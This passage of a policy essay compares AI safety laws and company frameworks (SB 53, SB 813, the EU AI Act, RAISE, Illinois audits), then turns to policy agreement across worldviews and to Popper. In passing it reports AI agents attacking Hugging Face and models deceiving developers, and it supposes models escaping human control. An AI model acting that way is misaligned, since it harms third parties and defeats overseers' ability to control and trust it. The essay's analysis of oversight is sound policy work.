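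They partly agreed with him about thresholds. They concluded that computing power predicts risk poorly, because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model, and that governments should use it at most as an easy first filter. They strengthened this criticism after receiving more than 60 comments on the draft. They also warned against generic thresholds based on the developer's size, since a small company such as DeepSeek can train an important model. They thought measuring a model's dangerous abilities directly would be better in principle, but doubted that enough of the available tests were reliable.

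Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Any developer above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

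So the computing threshold that Newsom had rejected came back unchanged in SB 53, alongside a threshold based on the developer's size. The law reserves its heavier duties for companies that meet both tests, so it isn't quite what Bommasani and colleagues had warned against. Sparing small companies is also a reasonable aim. But the law would still miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power, which was Newsom's main objection to SB 1047.

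The report did influence how California will review its thresholds. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update them. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law will cover them, how easy the threshold is to apply, and whether outsiders can check it. Bommasani and colleagues had listed the same three practical considerations.

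The review has a flaw, though. Under SB 53, the Department assesses whether the definition still identifies models "at the frontier", not whether it identifies dangerous ones. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take only about 10²⁵ in 2027, so someone worried about that ability would want to lower the threshold. But if companies were training their best models with 10²⁷ operations in 2027, someone who wanted the law to follow the frontier would want to raise it. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, but left that problem for another law.

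Politics explains much of the rest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced this power with yearly advice from the Department.

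They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that do harm. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it under that heading only if somebody dies or is injured. A separate category, for models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, requires no injury. But many near misses would fit neither category. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition, so that officials would not be overwhelmed by reports, but they had also wanted agencies to be able to widen it. SB 53 leaves that to the legislature.

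SB 53 is weaker than the vetoed bill, even though the evidence of danger grew stronger between the two. It doesn't require audits or prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A fairly good policy argument for this approach is that disclosure should come first because it produces the evidence for later rules. But nobody had discovered in the meantime that audits don't work or that a state official would misuse the power to adjust a definition.

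### SB 813

In September 2026 California returned to outside assessment. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide what qualifies an auditor as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must disclose the metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must publish its criteria, review them regularly and consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations. If someone sues a developer over harm its AI caused, a court may consider an audit but needn't treat it as conclusive.

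The January version of the bill would have set up a state commission on AI standards (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026), but the final law gives the work to an existing agency. A companion law creates a public registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

The law's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, credits the Governor's expert group with the idea. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he also mentions alarming news about AI agents from the week of the signing. That news can't explain the vote, because the Senate had already approved the final text on August 30. The expert group's argument probably mattered more, as did the scheme being voluntary, which gives companies less to oppose.

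SB 813 makes sense only if somebody can assess AI risks competently and independently. METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face shows why this is hard. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that the investigators used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. SB 813 lets auditors accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but that condition wouldn't remove this kind of dependence. An investigator may need a developer's models to read tens of thousands of messages between agents, and those models may overlook the same things the attackers did.

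### The European Union's presumption

The AI Act, which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks. It then has to test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

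A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is exceptional and poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Commission may consider the model's test results, the amount of training data, and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use the model. They add that a scientific panel can alert the Commission to dangerous models below the threshold. The Commission can therefore correct both kinds of mistake one model at a time, without changing the threshold, but California has no equivalent.

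The Commission can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, which is much faster than passing a new law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend this by another three.

The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations counts as a systemic risk under EU rules but isn't covered by SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that the computing power used for the leading models grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would take about 20 months to go from the European threshold to California's. Models aren't known to become dangerous at either threshold. A low threshold makes more sense in Europe than it would in California, because a developer in Europe can argue that its model isn't a systemic risk.

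The duties for new models began in August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order a company to withdraw one. These powers could be more informative than the threshold, because a company can't hide an inconvenient test result if the Commission can rerun the test. But developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a few months of enforcement can't show much about whether the system works.

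Velthoven and Marcus count the AI Act among the premature attempts to regulate AGI to which Deutsch's comparison with starships applies. This is mostly wrong as a description of the Act's rules. "General-purpose" in the Act means only that a model can competently do a wide range of tasks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. That is above the European threshold, and hardly anyone thinks GPT-4 is an AGI. Unlike a starship, a model like this already exists, so the Commission can test it, read its documentation and find out who uses it.

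The complaint has some merit, though. The Act's introduction lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible systemic risks. And because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, it would automatically cover an AGI if a company put one on the market. If Deutsch is right that an AGI would be a person, rules for testing and withdrawing a product would be badly wrong for it. But that is a reason for legislators to amend the Act if such a system appears, not for the Commission to stop regulating today's chatbots.

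### Commitments that companies can rewrite

Companies have come closer than legislators to stating in advance what observations would change their behavior. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described two levels of dangerous ability. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. In cybersecurity, Critical meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. It also said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

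That threshold became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, and it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

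The threshold evidently made a difference. More than a year before it had such a model, OpenAI had written down what would worry it, and it acted when that happened. But OpenAI also judged whether Astra had crossed the threshold, which safeguards were good enough, and when to resume work. Anyone outside the company who thought it had moved too fast could only complain.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, until the safeguards caught up. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this pledge and relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

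An earlier change also came shortly before a deadline. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, Anthropic narrowed those rules so that they no longer required protection against theft by its most sophisticated insiders. It may have had good reasons, since companies often discover that a standard is impractical shortly before it applies.

Popper dealt with a similar problem in science, where people can always rescue a theory from an awkward result by redefining its terms or adding an exception. He proposed accepting only changes that make the theory easier to refute. The 2026 rewrite's rules on pausing do poorly by this standard. Anyone could have noticed if Anthropic had kept training without the required safeguards, but whether its lead over a competitor is "significant" is largely a matter of judgment. The risk reports do better because they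 give outsiders more claims to check.

Anthropic's supporters can say it learned something. The old pledge assumed that one company's pause would make the world safer. If less careful competitors take its place, that assumption is false, and it would be foolish to keep a promise that does no good. But the problem was not new, since the October 2024 version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The rewrite would look more like learning if Anthropic had also said in 2023 how close its competitors would have to be before it gave up the pledge.

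So a published threshold may still be a real test of the model even if the company can rewrite it, since everyone can see whether the company changes it after a bad result. It is a much weaker test of whether the company will stop, because the company can withdraw the commitment when keeping it goes against its interests.

SB 53 strengthens such commitments a little. A large developer must follow its published framework, may not make misleading claims about doing so, and must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It can still make the change even if the justification is weak. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one, so California can't automatically enforce a promise made in the policy.

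### Audits that produce knowledge

States have had difficulty enacting independent audit requirements for AI. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which included them, and the California legislature removed them from SB 53. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required an annual outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and had already agreed with legislators to amend it, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

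The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The amendments seem to have dropped the audit requirement, since Levi and colleagues write that Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring an audit. New York did keep one advantage, a new office in its financial services department that can make rules and so may be able to correct some mistakes without a new law.

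Uniform rules are easier for companies to follow, and Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But copying also spreads any mistake in the original and makes it harder to notice. If New York had used a different threshold, people could have compared which dangerous models each state missed.

Illinois kept the audit requirement. The auditor will check whether a company has followed its safety framework and recommend improvements, according to DLA Piper (2026). Wilson Sonsini adds that the company must hand over everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the state, according to Greenberg Traurig.

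This could produce knowledge that nobody outside the companies has now. Suppose a company's framework promises that, before each model is released, outside experts will test whether it can help someone make biological weapons. An auditor might find that the tests on two of the last five models finished after release. The public would learn that the promise was unreliable, and the company would have to explain itself or do better.

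An audit would only work if the framework is specific enough for a company to violate. If a company promises to test its models "where appropriate", an auditor can hardly ever find a violation. SB 1047 would have required objective standards detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had met them. California's SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, and Illinois based its law largely on SB 53. A company that wants a clean audit therefore has a reason to write a vague framework. The auditor's recommendations may be the best defense against this, because an auditor can say publicly that a promise is too vague to check.

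Finding out whether audits prevent harm will be much harder. Illinois can't compare itself with states that don't require them, because the same few companies sell the same models everywhere. It can only count incidents over time, and there may be very few. Suppose the law covers six companies, each with a 10 percent chance of a serious incident in any year without audits. Over five years, the state would expect three incidents if audits do nothing and one or two if they halve the risk.

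Now suppose that only one incident, or none, occurs in those five years. The chance of this is about 18 percent if audits don't work and 55 percent if they do. Someone who began with an even chance that audits halve the risk should then raise it to

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.18) ≈ 0.75

So even after five years with a very good record, there would still be a one in four chance that the audits had done nothing. The state could learn much faster from near misses, which are presumably far more common than disasters, but California's legislators mostly took them out of SB 53's reporting rules.

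## Can people who disagree about the foundations agree on policy?

The Illinois legislators who voted for yearly audits did not have to agree on why AI might be dangerous. One could have feared that a model would escape human control, while another could have thought this was science fiction but not trusted large companies to keep their promises. Legal scholars and philosophers have studied how such agreements work and when they fail.

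### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people in a legal dispute agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two judges with incompatible theories of punishment, for example, may still agree that ten years is too long a sentence for stealing a bicycle.

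Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with John Stuart Mill's observation that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends. Sunstein suggests that such agreements matter in democratic discussion as well as in court. The philosopher Jacques Maritain described a meeting in the late 1940s where people with violently opposed ideologies agreed on a list of human rights, "on condition that no one asks us why".

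Agreements can be incomplete in different ways. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguishes agreement on abstract phrases, such as freedom of speech, from agreement on particular practices. Agreeing on abstract phrases helps people write a constitution, which they can then live under more easily if they agree on practices. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) adds agreement on mid-level principles. People may agree that a government can't discriminate by race, while disagreeing about both the theory behind this rule and what it forbids in a particular case. In AI policy, "AI should be safe" is an abstract phrase that hardly anyone opposes. "Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year" describes a practice, and it is fairly easy to check whether a developer has followed it.

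John Rawls's "overlapping consensus" is a related but more demanding idea. Rawls argued that people with incompatible religions and philosophies can live under the same principles of justice because each can support those principles for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. A Catholic may defend religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because the state should not judge anyone's faith. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win. A company that accepts audits to avoid stricter rules has agreed to a truce of this kind.

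Sunstein's approach works partly because people keep their deepest reasons out of the discussion, which seems to conflict with even the weak demand that policymakers state their assumptions. But people still give narrow reasons, such as why 10²⁶ operations is the right threshold, and these are usually the easiest to check.

### Stix and Maas's proposal

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who study AI governance, proposed incompletely theorized agreements for AI policy. They worried about a split between people who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who work on more distant ones, such as losing control of very advanced AI. They thought such agreements suit a dispute that nobody is likely to resolve soon, when some practical problem can't wait.

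Both groups could, for instance, support measures against AI-generated disinformation. Someone concerned with the present might want to protect the next election, while someone concerned with the future might want a society that can still think clearly when more dangerous systems arrive. Stix and Maas also suggested limits on military AI and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

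They drew on the history of other technologies. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in 2003, which may have reduced their political influence. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on safety standards for recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed missile defenses helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to limit them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Three selected cases can't show that unity causes success, but Asilomar illustrates the method. Its organizers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, which presumably made it easier to agree on laboratory safety.

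Stix and Maas admitted that a hasty agreement might end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. They also warned against settling for vague principles such as "responsible AI development", because people then stop discussing their differences without getting a usable rule.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have one of the most developed practice-first positions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because organizations change slowly. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and clear productivity gains, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

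In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that experts will ever reach a consensus on catastrophic risk. They don't think compromise will solve the problem either, because a measure that helps in one future can do harm in another. Licensing powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market in a few companies. Making powerful models freely available would reduce that concentration, but might release something nobody can control.

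Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that will still be helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. For example, governments could fund research on how criminals use AI and count the evidence a policy will produce among its benefits.

Their other main goal is resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. They sort resilience measures into four groups. The first three, which they call "no regret", cover protecting democratic institutions such as a free press, building expertise in government, and setting up practical defenses such as early warning systems and incident reports. The fourth includes promoting competition and open models, which anyone can download and modify. They admit that these measures might make a superintelligence harder to control, but cautiously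 recommend them as long as governments are ready to change course.

The fourth group doesn't meet their own standard. A government can stop encouraging companies to release open models, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to approve a tool that predicts sepsis, but 76 percent of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

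The two sides also disagree about what Narayanan and Kapoor call "speculative" risks, which further research might show to be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophe from misaligned AI in this category, but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project also says that in early March 2020, people who relied on base rates thought the worst outcomes from the new coronavirus were unlikely, while people who extrapolated the growth in cases expected a pandemic.

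One pandemic doesn't show that extrapolation is generally the better method. But the project makes a fair point about consistency, since Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will erode social trust, and nobody has a tested model of that either. Despite these disagreements, the project calls the two "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

### What the two groups agreed on

In July 2025, members of both groups attended a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who was there, brought the wider group together and drafted a statement of what they agreed on. After several rounds of rewriting, they published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

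Both groups use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived within a decade. They disagree about how likely it is to arrive that soon.

On policy, they agree on the following:

- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures and publish detailed reasons for thinking their systems are safe.
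- Independent auditors should evaluate these systems regularly during training and again at the end.
- Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers should have stronger legal protection.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow AI progress and help test models.
- Governments should watch for any company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research rapidly and in secret.

They also agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

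The proposal on audits goes further than the Illinois Act, under which auditors check whether a company has followed its own safety plan. The proposed auditors would evaluate the AI itself. The agreement on secret acceleration is more surprising, because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research done by AI would lead to superintelligence. They think progress would still depend on slow feedback from the outside world. But if AI did improve very quickly, they think secrecy would prevent anyone outside the company from responding in time.

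Most of these measures help a government gather information, and the common-ground essay offers much less guidance on how to act on it. If an auditor reported that a half-trained model was dangerous, the writers might disagree about whether to stop the training. They are also a small group who were willing to work together. People who oppose all mandatory rules, or who want to ban advanced AI, might not have signed.

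### If the shared forecast fails

The two groups also expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with most people having jobs and AI unable to "independently discover new science".

Two months later, an AI solved an Erdős problem more or less on its own, and in October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts written by a model. Whether this contradicts the forecast depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how much human help "independently" allows. People still choose most of the problems, and AI agents have done badly at open-ended research. The forecast hasn't clearly failed, but it looks much less likely to hold than it did, and it still has more than two years to run.

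It may no longer be a shared forecast, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, now puts his median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his July 2026 interview. An AI that could do all of that research would presumably be discovering new science.

Kokotajlo's current recommendations give some evidence about whether the policy agreement depends on the forecast. He still recommends whistleblower protections and more expertise in government, but he no longer seems to think these measures are nearly enough. He also wants governments to track AI chips and limit how much of their computing power companies use for research, perhaps by requiring that 80 percent of it go to serving customers.

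Narayanan and Kapoor would also have little reason to give up the agreed measures if their forecast failed, since they support transparency and audits whether progress is fast or slow. In their essay with the *AI 2027* writers, they accept that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, their view of AI as a normal technology would have failed or stopped being useful. In that case, there would mainly be less time to put the measures in place. Spending a few years setting up audits is reasonable if nothing dramatic will happen before 2029. If AI research is about to be automated, people who agree on audits may still disagree about whether they can wait for them.

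### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Robust decision-making is a method for choosing a policy when people can't agree on how likely different futures are. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, did much to develop it. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures, look for those in which it does badly, and revise it. They want a robust policy, which does acceptably well in every future they judge plausible, rather than the best policy for the most likely future.

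They often compare policies by "regret", which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best choice for that future would have been. Suppose a government is choosing between audits, licensing and an internationally enforced slowdown. In the gradual future, AI improves and spreads slowly. In the fast future, AI takes over most AI research. The table uses invented numbers for the total cost of each policy and the harm it fails to prevent, in billions of dollars, with the regret in parentheses:

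| Policy | Gradual future | Fast future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 2 (0) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Licensing | 20 (18) | 60 (20) | 20 |
| Slowdown | 70 (68) | 40 (0) | 68 |

Licensing isn't the best policy in either future, but its largest regret is smaller than that of any other option. A government that mainly wanted to avoid a big mistake could choose it without saying how likely each future is.

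But this result depends on which futures are in the table. Without the fast future, audits are best. Suppose the government keeps both futures and adds a third, in which a few companies capture the regulator and use its powers to shut out rivals. If audits would cost 5 there, licensing 150 and a slowdown 160, the largest regrets become 60, 145 and 155, so audits are best. If the third future is instead one in which AI escapes human control, the costs might be 1,000, 900 and 300. The largest regrets would then be 700, 600 and 68, and the slowdown would be best.

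Narayanan and Kapoor would want the table to include the captured regulator, and *AI 2027* would support including the escape. Deutsch, who thinks an AGI would be a person, might add a future in which the controls themselves provoke a revolt. So people can still disagree about the foundations when they decide which futures to include.

Probabilities also matter. In the original table, audits have the lowest expected loss if the chance of the fast future is below about 31 percent, and the slowdown has the lowest if that chance is above about 71 percent. The regret method ignores these probabilities and treats a future with a 1 percent chance exactly like one with a 50 percent chance. Whoever decides that a future is plausible enough to include has therefore made a rough judgment of its probability, and should explain that judgment.

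RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* points out that the threshold for AGI may be unknowable, and that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and armed forces whether or not a company has crossed it. This is a good reason to include AGI and to plan for more than gradual change, but it doesn't determine the numbers in the table.

### Measures with several uses

At a meeting in January 2026, members of Congress and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment discussed "no-regrets" actions the US government could take on AGI, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). A strategy can also aim for robustness. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues against an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest. It draws on the Cold War, when both superpowers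 came to rely on being able to survive an attack. It proposes making American AI more resilient so that a rival gains less by striking first or getting ahead.

Dean Ball argues for robust measures on the grounds that many of them solve an ordinary problem as well as an extreme one. For example, some of the technical work that could stop a chatbot from helping with a bioweapon could also stop it from encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts. A legislator who thinks the bioweapon danger is a fantasy can still support the work because it could protect teenagers.

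Ball favors several imperfect defenses against bioweapons. Companies that make DNA to order should check their customers and screen the sequences they order. If someone gets around the screening by ordering short pieces from different companies, monitoring for new diseases may still detect the resulting disease. Several defenses together are much stronger than any one of them, though an attacker skilled enough to get past one is also more likely to get past the others.

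According to Wiblin, Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, yet he opposes most early regulation because he thinks bad rules are hard to undo. So people can agree on the forecast and still disagree about policy. But the effects of waiting can also be hard to undo. Ball himself says that an AI company worth $50 trillion would be a serious problem, and a government that waited until one existed might no longer be able to regulate it.

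### Where the foundations start to matter

Other measures cost enough that whether they are acceptable depends on one's view of the risk. After eight weeks of argument, the median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 percent among the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics and 20 percent among its concerned participants. A measure that is certain to work is worth taking if its cost, as a share of the loss, is below the probability of the loss. Both groups should therefore accept such a measure if it costs less than 0.12 percent of the loss, reject it if it costs more than 20 percent, and disagree in between. If the measure would prevent only a tenth of catastrophes, the limits fall to 0.012 and 2 percent.

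To see roughly where particular policies fall, suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The skeptic would then pay up to $120 billion to remove the risk entirely, and the concerned participant would pay up to $20 trillion. The costs below are guesses, chosen only to show how the argument works:

| Policy | Assumed cost | Share of the risk it must remove to satisfy the skeptic | Share it must remove to satisfy the concerned participant |
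|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | $1 billion | 0.8 percent | 0.005 percent |
| Licensing | $300 billion | Not worth it even at 100 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Enforced slowdown | $10 trillion | Not worth it even at 100 percent | 50 percent |

Both should accept audits, unless the skeptic thinks they are almost useless, but they should disagree about licensing. A slowdown is near the top of the range even for the concerned participant, and both should reject it if it cost more than $20 trillion. A different cost estimate could change any of these conclusions. For example, if licensing cost only $50 billion, the skeptic would accept it as long as it removed at least 42 percent of the risk.

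They could also disagree about how large the loss would be. Human extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, which some people consider far worse than the deaths of everyone alive. If counting those generations made the loss ten times as large, the skeptic would pay up to $1.2 trillion and might accept licensing too. A theory of knowledge can't settle whether to count them this way, because that is an ethical question.

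A theory of knowledge matters most for policies in the middle, like licensing. Whether a government should use an estimate closer to 0.12 percent or to 20 percent depends partly on how far it should trust arguments about dangers nobody has seen. A government can decide on audits without answering that question.

### RAND's diagnosis and AI 2040

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI is looking for common ground that doesn't depend on how people define AGI. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, people need a way of living with it that leaves them meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to make this possible. They hope this common ground will turn a polarized debate into work on concrete strategies.

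Their framework has attracted interest in China. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version for a research center at Fudan University, highlights the claim that China and the United States share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". This is a real basis for talks, but the phrase is abstract enough to support opposing policies. One person might appeal to self-determination to defend open models, because they prevent a few companies from controlling everyone else, while another might appeal to it to oppose them, because people could lose control of the models.

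*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo's team published in 2026, is much more specific. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a proposal for a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within the next few years. Other countries with major AI programs or a part in making chips would join later. The deal has four principles:

- Ban runaway acceleration of AI research, to buy time for safety work.
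- Make AI research public, though not customers' conversations.
- Spread AI widely, and let other companies and countries catch up.
- Keep the progress reversible, so that if the deal collapses, nobody can race ahead with the computing power built up in the meantime. Countries would destroy data centers built since the deal began.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did. Kokotajlo's team thinks this is feasible because about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. They estimate the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

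Narayanan and Kapoor might like parts of this deal. They want more transparency, and they fear concentrated power as much as Kokotajlo does. But if they are right about AI, there will be no runaway acceleration, so banning it would do no harm, but the inspections, the limits on research and the threat to destroy data centers would still be serious burdens. Unlike an audit law, the deal would also need two rival governments to accept it at about the same time.

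Even very worried people might hesitate. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15 percent even with the deal. For someone who started at 20 percent and accepted his figure, the deal would remove only a quarter of the risk, so they should pay at most 5 percent of the loss, or $5 trillion in the example above. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on us under current conditions, so the deal would be worth at least seven times as much to him. He and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent.

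### Disputes that surface in a crisis

One objection to agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons is that it may only postpone the argument until a worse time. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Stix and Maas count as a success, had this problem. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on its text in 1972, but not on how it applied to weapons nobody had built yet. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which hoped to build missile defenses in space, announced that the treaty allowed more testing than earlier administrations had believed.

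An AI agreement could fail in the same way, and much faster. Suppose an auditor finds that a company has secretly handed most of its research to AI. Kokotajlo might want the government to halt the research that day. Narayanan and Kapoor might want the company to publish what it had done while everyone else strengthened their defenses. The agreement that exposed the problem would give the government no basis for choosing between these responses.

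But the dispute would exist anyway, and without the audit the government might not know it had anything to decide. A shallow agreement can also do a lot of good before it breaks down. The missile treaty survived the argument of 1985 and remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002, 30 years after signing it. If governments had waited for a shared theory of nuclear deterrence, they might never have signed a treaty.

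This is a good reply for measures that are useful however the later dispute turns out, as audits probably are. It is weaker if people treat the agreement as a reason to stop arguing. The two sides in the common-ground essay have not stopped, and say they are developing measurements that would show early which of their two futures is arriving. They could also write down what each would want a government to do if an audit found secret acceleration. That would expose the disagreement while there was still time to discuss it, but would also make agreement harder to reach. If the Illinois bill had specified when the state must shut down a company's research, it might not have passed.

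## What would AI policy designed to correct its own errors look like?

People who support a law for different reasons may all be wrong about it. If the law requires audits, for example, the auditors might miss every dangerous model, or spend a lot of money and find nothing. Karl Popper thought a political system should above all make such mistakes easy to notice and reverse, and that this mattered more than who was in charge.

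### Popper's theory of politics

In *From the archives*, an essay for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) proposed asking how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, instead of who should rule, the question political philosophers have asked since Plato. He had written in *Der Spiegel* (1987) that there are really only two forms of state, distinguished by whether their people can do this.

This defense of democracy doesn't require voters to be right. Popper thought that people often misjudge a government, but that living under it gives them some qualification to judge it, even if they could never have designed its policies. This argument works less well for AI safety, because voters can't easily tell whether an audit law prevented a disaster or whether there was never going to be one, so somebody has to produce visible evidence of whether the law works.

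Popper also wanted voters to know whom to blame, which is why he favored two-party systems over coalitions. Deutsch complained to Patel that American checks and balances spread responsibility so thinly that "nobody is ever to blame for anything". But Popper wanted checks and balances too, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, and that conflicts with making it clear who is to blame. After an AI accident, for example, the developer could blame the auditor, who could blame the state agency's instructions. A law can keep auditors independent and still name one official who is responsible for whether the audits work.

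Popper recommended making reforms through what he called piecemeal social engineering. A government changes one institution at a time, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved" (quoted by Econlib). He contrasted this with utopian engineering, which remakes a whole society from a blueprint. When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. The planners also need so much power that they tend to silence the critics who could have told them what was going wrong.

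It can be hard to tell whether a project is piecemeal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he was writing his main political books. He sympathized with the revolution at the time, which probably made it harder for him to judge.

Popper's warning applies to companies as well as governments. An AI company that expects its products to transform most occupations within a few years is attempting a larger change than most planners ever have, and the effects will be hard to untangle. Popper worried mainly about planners who could force people to obey, and an AI company can't force customers to buy its chatbot. But the chatbot can still harm people who never chose to use it, such as the targets of a cyberattack it carries out for someone else.

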